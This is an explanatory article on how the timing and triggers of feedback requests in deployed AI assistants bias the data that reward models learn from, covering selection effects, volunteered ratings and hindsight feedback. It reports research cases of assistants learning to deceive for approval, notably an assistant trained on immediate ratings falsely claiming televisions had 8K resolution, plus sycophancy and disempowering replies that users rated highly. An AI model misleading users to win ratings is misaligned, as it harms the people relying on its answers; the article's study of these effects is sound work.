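# Deciding when a deployed AI system asks its users for feedback, and how the decision biases what it learns

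## How a user's judgement reaches a trained model

Companies that run AI assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude collect feedback from users, who might click a thumbs-up under a reply or pick the better of two replies. Developers use this feedback to compare versions of a model, and some also train new models on it so that they produce more of what users approved of. Most conversations produce no feedback. Whether one does depends partly on the user and partly on the *sampling policy*, the rule in the software that determines which interactions lead to a request for feedback. A model trained on the feedback learns the tastes of the users who gave it, as expressed in the conversations where they did so.

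### Three gates

A tenant might ask an assistant how to get a deposit back from a landlord and receive a page of advice. Three conditions must be met before the tenant's opinion of that advice becomes training data.

- **A, asking.** A = 1 if the software shows the tenant a request for feedback, and 0 if it doesn't. The chance that A = 1 for a given interaction is the *asking probability* (statisticians call it a propensity).
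- **R, responding.** R = 1 if the tenant gives an answer. The share of requests that yield one is the *response rate*.
- **Y, the judgement.** Say Y = 1 if the tenant found the advice useful and 0 if not. The tenant has this opinion whether or not anyone records it, but the developer learns it only when R = 1.

If a system asks for feedback in 2% of conversations and users answer 10% of those requests, 10,000 conversations produce 200 requests and 20 answers, so each answer represents 500 conversations.

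Users can also give an answer when A = 0. Many chat products keep thumbs buttons permanently under every reply, and a user who clicks one without being asked gives *volunteered feedback*. An answer to a request is *solicited feedback*. The developer controls the first gate for solicited feedback but no gate for volunteered feedback. The response rate for volunteered feedback is the share of unprompted interactions in which the user clicks a button.

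A *trigger* is the condition that sets off a request for feedback, and four kinds matter here. A random trigger decides by chance, for each conversation, whether to ask. An uncertainty trigger fires when a model's estimate of the reply's quality is uncertain. A disagreement trigger fires when several judges, human or automated, score the same reply differently. An event trigger fires when a particular event occurs, such as the user asking for the reply again.

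A user who gives no feedback has not necessarily disliked the reply. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) explain why in *Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment*, using the case of users who copy a reply. Users copy a reply only when they like it and are also inclined to act, so those who don't copy it may have disliked it, or may have been satisfied but had no reason to copy anything. The mix differs by setting, because people copy good answers to factual questions into their notes but rarely copy open-ended chat, however much they enjoy it. Copying is *implicit* feedback, which a developer infers from behaviour, but the same reasoning applies when a user doesn't press a thumbs button.

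### From an answer to a reward model

The tenant's answer can take two forms. A *rating* judges a single reply, with a thumbs up or down or a score from 1 to 5. A *comparison* shows two replies to the same question and records which one the user prefers. According to Lambert's book *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, developers commonly train on comparisons and keep ratings as extra information. Some interfaces also let people express how strongly they prefer a reply. One early project used an eight-point scale for this, though its training step still reduced each answer to a winner and a loser. Lambert notes that a comparison can be useful even when both replies are wrong, because the preferred one is still better than the other.

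To learn from comparisons a developer needs a formula that connects quality, which nobody observes, with choices. The usual one is the Bradley-Terry model, which also serves to rank sports teams from match results. It gives each reply a score $r$ and puts the probability that a user prefers reply 1 to reply 2 at

$$P(1 \succ 2) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_1 - r_2)}}$$

Suppose the tenant sees a short reply with a score of 1.4 and a long one with a score of 0.4. The gap is 1 and the formula gives 0.73, so about 73 in 100 such users should pick the short reply. Scores of 101.4 and 100.4 would also give 0.73, because the formula uses only the difference. A gap of 2 gives 0.88, and equal scores give 0.5.

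A *reward model* is the neural network that produces the scores. It takes a prompt and a reply and outputs one number. Training adjusts it until its predicted probabilities fit the recorded choices, which *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on deep learning theory, calls "logistic regression on reward differences". If the network predicts 0.73 for the short reply and the tenant picks it, the penalty is −ln 0.73, about 0.31. If the tenant picks the long reply, the penalty is −ln 0.27, about 1.31, and the adjustment narrows the gap between the two scores. When many users compare the same pair, the predicted probability settles at the share of *recorded* answers that favour the short reply. Users who didn't answer have no effect on it. *From Approximation to Emergence* treats the formula as a local approximation, in which the score stands for whatever people were responding to in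 the sampled examples, and explicitly does not claim that human values are literally a single number.

*Reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF) then uses the reward model as a stand-in for the user. The assistant writes replies to a large set of prompts, the reward model scores them, and the training algorithm makes high-scoring replies more likely and low-scoring ones less likely, usually with a penalty for drifting too far from the starting model. The reward model scores replies to every prompt in the set, including kinds of prompt on which no user ever gave a judgement. Training often combines its score with other signals. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) lists correctness and safety alongside whether users like a reply, and mentions that the April 2025 update to GPT-4o added thumbs data as a reward signal. The judgements can also come from people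 who aren't users. For the original ChatGPT, OpenAI randomly selected messages from conversations its trainers had held with the chatbot, generated alternative replies, and had the trainers rank them. The trigger was random and answering was the trainers' job, so the second gate hardly mattered, though it matters a great deal with ordinary users.

Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, document the whole path for the Meta AI chatbot. Its users can press and hold a reply to attach a heart, called a "Love Reaction". Nobody prompts them to, so A = 0 throughout, and about 0.1% of replies get one. The researchers assembled a million examples, labelled each reply 1 if it had a heart and 0 if it didn't, and raised the share with hearts to a tenth. They then trained a reward model to predict the chance of a heart. Because it learned from labels on single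 replies, this model didn't need the Bradley-Terry formula, which their helpfulness model used. Finally, they trained versions of an assistant on a mix of rewards for helpfulness, safety and hearts. In a live test, the version with the largest weight on hearts received 28% more of them than the version with no weight on them.

There is some evidence that hearts track satisfaction. Users who gave them at a higher rate on their first day were somewhat more likely to be active in the second week. An increase of ten percentage points in that rate was associated with 8% higher odds. The reward model's average scores also correlated at 0.95 with real heart rates across ten versions of the assistant, but this shows only that a model can predict hearts. In the notation above, the reward model learned the chance that a user likes a reply *and* reacts to it, so the zeros include every contented user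 who didn't react, such as a tenant who got the deposit back and never returned to say so. Han and colleagues observed that hearts cluster in companionship chats, recommendations and personal writing. The model also sometimes marked down justified refusals, since people seldom give them hearts. Filtering such cases out of the training set helped only marginally, so the team left them in and relied on the safety reward to compensate.

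### Selection on features and selection on the judgement

Every sampling policy leaves most interactions out. How much harm this does depends on what decides which ones go missing.

Under *selection on features*, the chance that a judgement enters the data depends only on things known before the judgement is made, such as topic or language. Suppose the assistant requests feedback after 10% of legal questions and 1% of recipe questions, and people respond equally often in both. Legal questions then appear ten times too often relative to recipes, which would skew an overall satisfaction figure. Within each topic, though, the feedback is still a fair sample of what users think of the assistant's answers. Because the developer chose both rates, it can correct the overall figure by counting each piece of recipe feedback ten times. It can't correct for a topic where the assistant never asks, because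 there is no feedback to count.

*Selection on the judgement* means that what a user thinks of a response affects how likely their judgement is to enter the data. Suppose 10,000 tenants see a short reply and a long one side by side, and 6,000 prefer the short one. The 4,000 who prefer the long one feel more strongly, and 10% of them vote, compared with 5% of the others. The developer records 300 votes for the short reply and 400 for the long one. The correct Bradley-Terry gap is ln(6,000/4,000), about 0.41 in favour of the short reply, but the reward model learns ln(300/400), about −0.29. Training then pushes the assistant towards long replies, which most tenants like less. More data doesn't help, because ten million tenants would produce the same ratio of votes.

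The worse problem is that the developer can't see the error. Here is the population just described next to a different one in which everybody is equally likely to answer:

| | Prefer short | Prefer long | Response rate (short / long) | Votes for short | Votes for long | Silent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opinionated minority | 6,000 | 4,000 | 5% / 10% | 300 | 400 | 9,300 |
| Even response | 4,286 | 5,714 | 7% / 7% | 300 | 400 | 9,300 |

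The two logs are identical. The reward model has the sign wrong in the first population but would be right in the second. Telling the two populations apart requires information from outside the log, such as the opinions of people who normally stay silent.

For solicited feedback, the chance that a judgement gets recorded is the probability of asking multiplied by the chance that the user responds. The developer sets the first and can write it down. The second may depend on the user's judgement, because the user has already read the reply. Selection on the judgement therefore happens mostly at the response step (R). It can also happen at the asking step (A) when an event triggers the request. For example, a request that appears after the user has angrily demanded a new answer reaches people because they were unhappy.

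### What products do now

Pattern G15-B in Microsoft's HAX Toolkit, a collection of design advice for AI products, covers feedback requests that the system initiates. Microsoft recommends it where a permanent feedback control is impractical or dangerous, or where a team needs answers about a particular feature or from a particular group. The designer decides how often to ask, and whether to ask everyone or groups of users in rotation. One listed pitfall is that "the sampling strategy for requesting user feedback introduces undesired bias in the data". Another is that users with moderate views may not answer, so that the judgement itself affects who responds. Microsoft advises teams to follow best practices and, if this second bias appears, to add other sources of data, but it gives no method for choosing the sample.

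When a user clicks thumbs up or thumbs down on a Copilot reply in Microsoft's office software, a pane opens and asks for reasons. Microsoft calls this "user-initiated" feedback. Separate surveys appear in the Microsoft 365 apps "from time to time". Someone who answers, dismisses or ignores a survey won't see it again for a while, and an internal process limits the number of surveys, but Microsoft doesn't say how long the pause lasts or what the limit is. The pause probably makes heavy users less likely to be asked in any given session, because more of their sessions fall within it.

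ChatGPT has thumbs buttons and occasionally asks users which of two replies they prefer. OpenAI looks at both kinds of feedback when it tries out a candidate model on a small number of users. Under OpenAI's *How your data is used to improve model performance*, the entire conversation attached to a piece of feedback may also be used for training, even if the user has opted out of training in general. In *Give users an option to opt out of response selection*, a post on OpenAI's community forum, a user objects to unpaid testing and reports deleting the chat whenever a comparison appears. This is a clear case of A = 1 and R = 0, though one complaint is little evidence of how common such cases are. Google's AI Studio, a site where developers try out its models, has a similar feature called Inline Preference Voting, which users might "occasionally" see, according to Google's *Feedback* policy.

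When a user clicks a thumbs rating in Anthropic's consumer apps, the company stores the whole conversation for up to five years and may train models on the feedback, according to its article *Is my data used for model training?*. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant, also has a session survey with the question "How is Claude doing this session?" and the options 1, 2, 3 or dismiss. This prompt records only the rating, but users may then be asked for permission to upload the transcript. According to its *Data usage* documentation, Anthropic doesn't train models on either the rating or a transcript shared this way, so the survey can inform product decisions but isn't used to train a reward model.

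This survey is also a rare case where the asking probability is visible. A setting named `feedbackSurveyRate` sets the chance, from 0 to 1, that the survey appears in an eligible session. By default Anthropic sets the rate remotely and doesn't state it. Where customers reach Claude through Amazon's, Google's or Microsoft's cloud services, which don't receive the remote setting, the built-in rate is 0.005, or one eligible session in 200. Even when the rate is known, the sample isn't a simple random draw from all sessions. The entry for the setting doesn't define "eligible", and users and their employers can change the rate. Turning off telemetry also turns off the survey by default, so programmers who do this to protect their privacy drop out at A.

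Beyond that one number, these documents disclose very little about sampling. OpenAI and Google give neither a rate nor a trigger for their side-by-side comparisons, so an outsider can't tell whether the software picks conversations at random or selects them for particular features. None of the four companies gives a response rate. Lambert writes that, as of 2026, no open model has come with fully open human preference data and the methods used to collect it.

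## Decide what the answers should represent and at what moment to ask

Before choosing a trigger, a developer has to decide what the answers should measure. "Average user satisfaction" can have different values depending on what the developer counts.

### Counting conversations or counting people

Suppose an assistant has 10 heavy users, who each have 100 conversations a month and are satisfied with 90% of them. It also has 1,000 light users, who each have one conversation a month, and 60% of these users are satisfied. Assume everyone answers when asked, so nonresponse doesn't bias the results.

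Of the 2,000 conversations, 900 + 600 = 1,500 went well, or 75%. Averaging over the 1,010 users gives (10 × 0.9 + 1,000 × 0.6) / 1,010, or about 60%. Both figures are correct. The first measures how often a conversation goes well, and the second measures how well the assistant serves the average user. The first can also rise without any user becoming happier. If the heavy users double their use, it rises to 80% while the per-user figure stays at 60%.

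A sampling policy favours one of these units even if nobody chose it. Asking at random in 5% of conversations produces about 50 requests to the ten heavy users and 50 to the thousand light users, so the raw average is near 75%. The developer can get the per-user figure from the same answers by dividing each answer's weight by the number of conversations that user had. The developer can also draw users at random and pick one conversation from each, though a draw of 100 users would include only about one heavy user. Limiting requests per user also moves the raw average towards the per-user figure. Counting users requires the developer to recognise them when they return, and someone who uses the assistant without an account may look like a new light user every time.

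Evaluation and training can require different samples of answers. A team deciding whether to release a new version needs answers that represent the people the release will affect, or that are weighted to do so. Training a reward model requires enough answers about each kind of prompt, including rare ones. If 1% of conversations are about medication, 1,000 random answers will include about ten on that subject. Ten are enough for an overall average, because medication counts for little in it, but a reward model can learn almost nothing about good medication advice from them. The developer can deliberately collect 200 such answers for training and weight them back down to 1% when computing the average.

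The choice of unit also affects training. Suppose the assistant offers a terse reply and a fuller one in each of those 2,000 conversations. Heavy users choose the terse reply 80% of the time and light users 40% of the time. Counted by conversation, terse replies win 1,200 to 800, a Bradley-Terry gap of about 0.41 in their favour. Counted by user, they get only about 40% of the vote, and the gap is −0.39. The same clicks would train the assistant to be brief or to explain itself, depending only on whether they are weighted by conversation or by user. A reward model might learn both preferences if it could distinguish the two groups by their prompts. Otherwise, it would have to favour one group, and statistics can't determine which one that should be. A company might favour the heavy users because they pay, or the light users because it wants newcomers to stay.

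### What the user knows when the request appears

The tenant who asked about a deposit can judge immediately whether the advice is clear and polite. At the end of the session, the tenant can also judge whether the follow-up questions led to anything useful, but one rating for a whole session doesn't show which replies made it high or low. The software also has to infer when a session is over. Someone who gives up halfway may never see the request, and Meta found that thumbs-up cluster at the end of chats. The tenant won't know whether the landlord paid until weeks later. By then many users will have forgotten the conversation, and the outcome also depends on the landlord. A programmer who runs the assistant's code at once sees the result within seconds, so there is little reason to wait.

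Timing therefore changes whose judgement the developer records, and it can also change the judgement itself, the Y of the previous section. Even if the developer asks a random sample of users for immediate ratings and all of them answer, the ratings measure immediate approval, and no reweighting can turn them into a measure of what users will think next month.

In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) looked for Claude conversations with "disempowerment potential", which they divide into three kinds. A conversation might lead the user towards false beliefs (reality distortion), have the AI make the user's moral judgements (value judgement distortion), or have it take over personal decisions (action distortion). For example, Claude might confirm that a partner is manipulative, or write a break-up message that the user sends unchanged. One Claude model screened out irrelevant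 conversations, and another graded the rest from "none" to "severe". More than 95% of the grades fell within one level of a human's, which is a fairly loose standard on a four-level scale. In 1.5 million consumer conversations from 12 to 19 December 2025, the most common severe kind was reality distortion potential, at 0.076%, or about one conversation in 1,300.

The approval figures come from a second sample of 563,612 conversations that users rated thumbs-up or thumbs-down between October 2024 and November 2025. Of these ratings, 79.8% were thumbs-up. Conversations with moderate or severe disempowerment potential had a higher thumbs-up rate than this for all three kinds of distortion.

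The pattern reversed when the transcript suggested that the harm had happened. Approval fell substantially below the baseline when users appeared to have acted against their own values on Claude's advice, or to have adopted value judgements that weren't their own. But users who had adopted false beliefs, and in some cases acted on them, still gave more thumbs-up than average. Asking these users later might not have helped, because a delay improves the answer only if the user learns something in the meantime, and most showed no sign of having discovered the mistake.

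The reversal is weaker evidence than it looks. The grading model counted a case as action distortion only if the user regretted an action and blamed the AI for it. People who write "you made me do stupid things" will probably give fewer thumbs-up, so part of the drop comes from the definition. The grading of false beliefs didn't depend on regret in the same way, which may partly explain the exception. The comparison is also between different conversations, since nobody rated the same advice before and after acting on it. And the method misses anyone who regretted the advice but never came back to the chat to say so. The finding about *potential* doesn't have the problem with regret, and it is more worrying for a developer who trains on thumbs ratings.

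Sharma and colleagues describe the people in the rated sample as self-selected, and expect it to over-represent both very good and very bad conversations compared with Claude's general traffic. They warn against comparing rates between the two samples. By November 2025, about 5% of rated conversations had mild reality distortion potential, while the figure for general traffic in December was about one in 60, according to Anthropic's summary of the study. The 79.8% average also gives each full month equal weight, because the team drew roughly 42,857 rated conversations from each, however many ratings users gave. The monthly rate ranged from 72.8% to 83.7%, so sampling in proportion to the number of ratings could have produced a somewhat different average.

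Reward models don't necessarily encourage such conversations, even though users rate them higher. The same team wrote 360 prompts designed to draw out disempowering replies, generated 32 replies to each, and used a reward model trained for helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness to pick the best. Its picks were disempowering about as often as the replies in general. Selecting replies with this model therefore didn't reproduce the preference seen in the raw thumbs ratings, but it didn't do much to reduce disempowering replies either.

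### Ratings given with hindsight

An experiment with a shopping assistant gives a cleaner comparison because the same people rated the advice twice. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, observe that someone who rates advice immediately has to predict how it will turn out, and that the advice itself influences the prediction. An assistant trained on such ratings can therefore raise its score by making users too optimistic. They propose showing evaluators the outcome before asking for a rating.

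In the training setup, a customer needed a product with a certain feature, such as a television with 8K resolution. The assistant could see the full specifications of three products, but the customer couldn't. A larger language model played the customers and chose the better of two service interactions. One version of the assistant learned from choices made right after the conversation. The other, trained with Reinforcement Learning from Hindsight Simulation (RLHS), learned from choices made after the simulated customer had decided whether to buy and found out whether the purchase met the requirement.

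With immediate feedback, satisfaction rose during training while the real benefit to the customer fell, eventually below zero. The researchers scored this benefit as 0 for buying nothing and −1 for buying something that lacked the required feature. A suitable purchase scored up to 1, depending on how close its price was to the cheapest suitable option. In one example, none of the televisions had 8K resolution. The assistant trained with hindsight said so, but the one trained on immediate feedback claimed that two of them did.

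The researchers then recruited 200 people online, and half used each assistant. Participants rated the service from 1 to 5 after deciding whether to buy, and again after buyers learned whether the product met the requirement.

| Feedback used in training | Rating before outcome | Rating after outcome | Benefit to customer | Regret rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate | 3.74 | 2.65 | −0.16 | 0.64 |
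| Hindsight | 3.69 | 3.71 | 0.43 | 0.23 |

A developer who collected only the first rating would have seen no real difference between the two assistants and slightly preferred the one that misled people. That assistant's immediate ratings did not correlate significantly with how much the customer benefited.

The conditions were artificial, since people chose among scripted questions, read prepared replies and learned the outcome from a screen within minutes, without spending their own money on a television. The outcomes used in training were also simulated by a model. Liang and colleagues argue that even an inaccurate simulation removes the incentive to mislead, as long as the simulated outcome doesn't depend on what the assistant told the customer. This condition is easier to meet for a question about a television's resolution than for one about a quarrel with a landlord. Developers of a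 deployed product can instead wait for real consequences before asking, which gives better-informed answers but from fewer people.

### The cost of interrupting someone

Some moments are also worse than others for the person being asked. Eric Horvitz of Microsoft Research spent years trying to put a price on this. Horvitz, Koch and Apacible (2004), in *BusyBody*, describe a program that occasionally asked office workers whether they were busy. It learned to predict the answer from their typing, window switching, calendars and whether a microphone picked up conversation. From the prediction it computed an expected cost of interruption:

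$$\text{ECI} = \sum_i p(I_i \mid E)\, C(I_i)$$

Here the $I_i$ are the possible states, such as busy and free, $E$ is the evidence from the sensors, and $C(I_i)$ is what the person would pay to avoid an interruption in that state. One participant put this at a dollar when busy and nothing when free. If the program estimates a 70% chance that this person is busy, the expected cost is 70 cents.

The 2004 version asked its own questions at random times, within limits the user set. A follow-up, *Experience Sampling for Building Predictive User Models* (Kapoor and Horvitz, 2008), uses the rule of asking only when the expected value of the answer exceeds the expected cost of the interruption. (Experience sampling means asking people about their state in the middle of daily life.) An answer's value is how much it should reduce the cost of the program's later mistakes. Kapoor and Horvitz set the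 cost of a question at $2 for a busy person and $1 for a free one. If there is a 70% chance that the user is busy, the expected cost is 0.7 × $2 + 0.3 × $1 = $1.70, so the program shouldn't ask for an answer worth $1.50. If the chance is 20%, the expected cost drops to $1.20 and the program should ask.

They tested four policies on 37 colleagues for two weeks, nine or ten per policy. Under the uncertainty policy, the system asked whenever it predicted a 25% to 75% chance that the person was busy. The last policy in the table added a method for setting aside old answers that no longer fitted the situation and recalling them later.

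| Policy | Questions per day | Answered "busy" | Accuracy after two weeks | Annoyance (1–10) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 21.4 | 73% | 66% | 7.4 |
| Uncertainty | 19.7 | 64% | 63% | 6.4 |
| Value against cost | 16.2 | 63% | 71% | 6.2 |
| Value against cost, with forgetting | 4.7 | 47% | 70% | 4.9 |

The last policy reached about the same accuracy as the others with far fewer questions. A chat assistant can't copy it directly, because nobody has a dollar figure for what one more thumbs-up adds to a reward model. The incentives also differ. BusyBody's users were training a program to protect their own time, and 22 of the 36 who filled in a survey thought the effort would be worth it. When a chat company asks for a rating, it gets most of the benefit from the user's effort, so that effort enters the calculation only if the company decides to include it.

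### Convenient moments are not typical moments

The "busy" column also shows how considerate timing biases the data. Under the random policy 73% of answers were "busy", and under the most selective one 47%. Kapoor and Horvitz counted this as a success, since the program was supposed to leave busy people alone, but anyone who used the selective policy's answers to estimate how busy the staff were would have badly underestimated it. The groups were small and contained different people, so the size of the gap is uncertain, but the policy was designed to produce a gap in this direction. To avoid this bias when measuring accuracy, Kapoor and Horvitz also asked everyone roughly two questions an hour at random times, whatever their policy.

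The same thing can happen to satisfaction. Suppose users are in a hurry in half of their conversations and satisfied with 50% of those, compared with 80% of the rest. True satisfaction is 65%, but a system that never interrupts hurried users will report 80%. If it asks in 1% of hurried conversations and 10% of the others, the developer can recover the 65% with the same weighting as for the recipe questions, provided that hurried users respond as often as others when asked, which they probably don't. The original BusyBody recorded "busy" whenever someone ignored its question while using the computer or talking. Inferring an answer from silence was reasonable for a question about being busy, but it wouldn't be for one about satisfaction.

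Asking at a convenient moment is courteous, and it may also produce better answers. Mehrotra (2015) points out in *Ask, but don't interrupt* that people who find a study burdensome may ignore its questions or answer them dishonestly. A randomly timed request that arrives at a terrible moment may therefore get a bad answer or none.

The choice of moment distorts the answers more when the moment is related to what the question measures. Lathia, Rachuri and colleagues (2013), in *Contextual Dissonance*, asked 22 smartphone users about their mood for a month and changed what triggered the questions every week. Users reported more negative feeling when asked after a call or text message than when asked while the screen was on, with averages of 2.05 and 1.39. The share who reported being alone ranged from 33% to 61% depending on the trigger. The sample was small and people dropped out, so the exact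 differences deserve little weight. A larger preregistered experiment with 395 people, *Side Effects of Experience-Sampling Protocols*, compared questions sent directly after someone unlocked their phone with questions sent less directly. People answered more of the less direct questions, though more slowly, and the states they reported didn't differ. People unlock their phones in all sorts of moods, whereas a call or message can affect their mood. By the same logic, delaying a feedback request by a minute is probably harmless, but waiting until the user has no urgent work left could change the answers considerably.

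## What you get if you never ask and wait for volunteers

A developer who doesn't want to interrupt anyone can put thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons under every reply and wait. This is still a sampling policy, in which the probability of asking is zero and users decide for themselves whether to give feedback. The developer can influence whether they click only through design, for example by hiding the buttons in a menu or requiring a reason after each click.

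### The error in the volunteers' average

Suppose 80% of users are satisfied, and that 2% of satisfied users click thumbs-up while 8% of dissatisfied users click thumbs-down. In 10,000 conversations, 8,000 satisfied users leave 160 thumbs-up and 2,000 dissatisfied users leave 160 thumbs-down, so the satisfaction rate calculated from the clicks is 50%.

Bethlehem (2009), in *Can We Make Official Statistics with Self-Selection Web Surveys?*, gives a general formula for this error. Let $p_k$ be the chance that user $k$ answers and $Y_k$ the user's judgement, 1 for satisfied and 0 for dissatisfied. On average the users produce $\sum p_k$ answers, of which $\sum p_k Y_k$ are positive. With a bar for the average over all users, answering or not, the expected share of positive answers is approximately

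$$\frac{\sum p_k Y_k}{\sum p_k} = \frac{\overline{pY}}{\bar p}$$

The covariance between answering and judgement is $C = \overline{pY} - \bar p\,\bar Y$, which is negative when dissatisfied users are more likely to answer. Subtracting the true average $\bar Y$ from the expected share gives

$$\text{error} \approx \frac{\overline{pY}}{\bar p} - \bar Y = \frac{C}{\bar p}$$

In the example, $\bar p$ = 0.8 × 0.02 + 0.2 × 0.08 = 0.032, and $\overline{pY}$ = 0.8 × 0.02 = 0.016. The covariance is 0.016 − 0.032 × 0.8 = −0.0096. Dividing by 0.032 gives −0.30, so the average of $Y$ in the log is 30 percentage points below the true average of 0.8.

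A bigger button that doubled both click rates would double both $C$ and $\bar p$, so the log would still show 50%. If the button instead added five points to each rate, making them 7% and 13%, the log would show 68%, because satisfied users would click about half as often as dissatisfied ones instead of a quarter as often. A higher response rate therefore reduces the bias only if it brings the ratio of the two groups' rates closer to 1.

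A low response rate does allow a larger error. Bethlehem puts the worst case at $S_Y\sqrt{1/\bar p - 1}$, where $S_Y$ is the standard deviation of the judgements. For the surveys of Statistics Netherlands, which about 70% of people answer, the worst case is 0.65 standard deviations. For 21minuten.nl, an open web survey that 170,000 people, or 1.3% of Dutch adults, completed in 2006, it is 8.61. In the thumbs example it is 220 percentage points, which is no help as a bound because a percentage can't be off by more than 100 points.

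### Why more clicks don't help

Meng (2018), in *Statistical Paradises and Paradoxes in Big Data (I)*, splits the error into three factors:

$$\bar Y_n - \bar Y_N = \rho \times \sqrt{\frac{1-f}{f}} \times \sigma$$

The left side is the average of the $n$ recorded judgements minus the average of all $N$. On the right side, $f = n/N$ is the share recorded, $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of all the judgements, and $\rho$ is the correlation between a judgement and whether it was recorded. Bethlehem's formula predicts the error from response probabilities, while Meng's gives the exact error in the data collected, for any selection process, as long as the recorded answers are truthful.

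In the thumbs example, $f$ is 0.032, which makes the middle factor 5.5, and $\sigma$ is 0.4. The correlation is −0.136, so the error is −0.136 × 5.5 × 0.4 = −0.30. The formula uses the share of conversations with a click, not the number of clicks, so 320 clicks from 10,000 conversations and 320,000 clicks from ten million have the same error.

For estimating overall satisfaction, any number of these clicks is only about as accurate as two answers from randomly drawn users. The typical error of a random sample of $n$ answers is $\sigma/\sqrt{n}$. With $\sigma = 0.4$, this equals the clicks' error of 0.30 when $n$ is about 1.8. Two answers can only show 0%, 50% or 100% satisfaction. A hundred random answers would typically be off by four points.

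In a large population, even a tiny correlation makes a sample much less accurate. Meng estimates from a survey on the 2016 US presidential election that the correlation between supporting Donald Trump and saying so was about −0.005. At that value, answers from 2.3 million people, 1% of eligible voters, are as accurate as a random sample of about 400. An analyst who treats the answers as a random sample won't notice the problem, because the usual margin of error shrinks as the data grow. If 320,000 clicks split evenly, the margin is ±0.17 percentage points around 50%, even if the true figure is 80%. Meng calls this the Big Data Paradox: "the more the data, the surer we fool ourselves". More data removes the bias only when the sample includes nearly everyone. *Unrepresentative big surveys* (2021), a statistics blog post, uses a 99% sample to illustrate how far most big data sets are from that.

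As with the tenants' votes, nobody can see the error from the log alone. Meng could estimate $\rho$ for 2016 because the election revealed the true vote. The Dutch election of 2006 allowed a similar check. According to Bethlehem, three polls using self-recruited web panels missed the result by 1.3 to 2.0 seats per party on average, even after weighting. A random sample of 2,600 people missed by 0.4, though its interviews were face to face, which may account for some of the difference. A chat assistant has no equivalent event that reveals the silent users' opinions.

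### Who volunteers

Online shops have collected volunteered ratings for decades. Schoenmueller, Netzer and Stahl (2020), in *The polarity of online reviews*, compiled more than 280 million reviews from 25 platforms. On most platforms, the majority of reviews are at the positive end of the scale, some are at the negative end, and few are in the middle. They conclude that people with extreme opinions are more likely to write reviews, and that this makes the reviews less informative. The stronger evidence for selection is that the degree of polarity varies between platforms with how selective customers are about what they review. Netzer also argues that the preferences of so many consumers should look more like a bell curve, according to Columbia Business School's *Why online reviews are mainly positive*. That is weak evidence on its own, because people tend to buy what they expect to like,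 and opinions needn't follow a bell curve. Selection probably doesn't explain the whole pattern, since Bondi and Rossi, in *Online Reviews*, count it as one of several distortions, along with prior expectations and strategic behaviour.

If people with strong feelings are more likely to click thumbs buttons, as *Correcting Selection Bias in Sparse User Feedback* (Morandi and Viswanathan, 2026) assumes in its simulations, most of the data will come from a minority. Suppose 10% of users hate a reply, 20% mildly dislike it, 50% mildly like it and 20% love it. If those who hate it click 10% of the time, those who love it 5%, and everyone else 1%, then 1,000 users will produce 27 clicks. Twenty of those will come from the 30% with strong feelings, and five from the 50% who mildly like the reply.

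Silence can be informative too. *The Limits of Reputation in Platform Markets* (Nosko and Tadelis, 2015) studied eBay, where sellers' ratings averaged over 99% positive and so gave buyers little information. The study divided each seller's positive ratings by all of the seller's transactions, so a buyer who left no rating counted against the seller. Buyers were more likely to return to eBay after dealing with sellers who scored well on this measure. In an experiment, eBay moved such sellers up the search results for randomly chosen buyers, and those buyers came back more often.

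On eBay, silence was a sign of dissatisfaction. In the thumbs example, it is a very slight sign of satisfaction, since 7,840 of the 9,680 silent users (81%) are satisfied. The eBay result may not carry over to chatbots, because a buyer may keep quiet to avoid a quarrel with a seller, while a chatbot user has nobody to offend. Nosko and Tadelis could tell what silence meant because they could see whether buyers came back.

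Even the direction of the error is uncertain for chat assistants. About 80% of the Claude ratings that Sharma and colleagues studied were thumbs-up. If dissatisfied users were four times as likely to click, as in the example, true satisfaction would be about 94%. If satisfied users were twice as likely to click, it would be about 67%. Meta's hearts have no negative counterpart.

*Constraining Participation* (Cooper and Zafiroglu, 2024) reports a May 2023 survey of 526 ChatGPT users, recruited through social media, AI forums and Prolific, a site that pays people to take part in studies. Of these, 76% had clicked a thumbs button and 29% had written comments. Daily users were more likely to have clicked, and people who had used AI tools before ChatGPT were more likely to have commented, though both associations were weak. Commenters mostly wanted to improve the system's performance, and social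 or ethical concerns were the least common of the listed motives. Among people who had given no feedback, the most common reason was not knowing they could (35%).

The survey deliberately recruited a high share of people who give feedback, so 76% is not a response rate. Cooper and Zafiroglu say that their respondents don't represent ChatGPT users in general. The respondents were early adopters, and 41% had previous experience with AI or data science tools. Daily users also have more opportunities to click, so the survey doesn't show that they click in a larger share of their conversations. If they did, the data would overrepresent them even more. In the earlier example, 10 heavy users have 100 conversations each and 1,000 light users have one each. If heavy users click in 4% of conversations and light users in 2%, the heavy users supply two thirds of the clicks, though they are only about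 1% of users.

Volunteers can also organise. Bethlehem describes a 2005 Dutch book prize decided by an open online vote. More than 90,000 people took part, and 72% chose a new Bible translation that wasn't among the nominees, after a campaign by Bible societies, a Christian broadcaster and a Christian newspaper. The rules allowed this. A large enough group of users could do the same with a thumbs button if they cared how the assistant answered some question.

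### Reading feedback out of the next message

Users also reveal what they think in the messages they type. A person who writes "no, I meant the other landlord" has criticised the last reply without pressing a feedback button. *Learning from Naturally Occurring Feedback* (2024) notes that people talking to each other seldom ask for scores but constantly signal whether they have understood or agree. A language model can search conversation logs for such signals, so users don't have to be interrupted or click anything.

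Shi, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *WildFeedback*, applied the idea to WildChat, a public collection of conversations with ChatGPT. They used GPT-4 to check each user message for nine signs of satisfaction, such as thanks or praise, and nine of dissatisfaction, such as a request for revision. About 12.8% of the 148,715 conversations with more than one exchange contained such signs. Dissatisfaction appeared in 13,582 conversations and satisfaction in 5,447, a ratio of five to two. In the Claude thumbs ratings, positive outnumbered negative by four to one. The products and users differ, but that probably doesn't explain the whole reversal. People who still need something have more reason to write back than people who are content with an answer.

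Shi and colleagues built training pairs from replies that users had complained about. The original reply was the losing half of each pair. GPT-4 summarised what the user seemed to want, and a model wrote a new reply to be the winner. Models trained on these pairs matched users' preferences better, on standard benchmarks and on a test in which GPT-4 judged replies against a checklist of the user's stated wishes. But the user never saw the winning reply, which was a model's guess at what they wanted.

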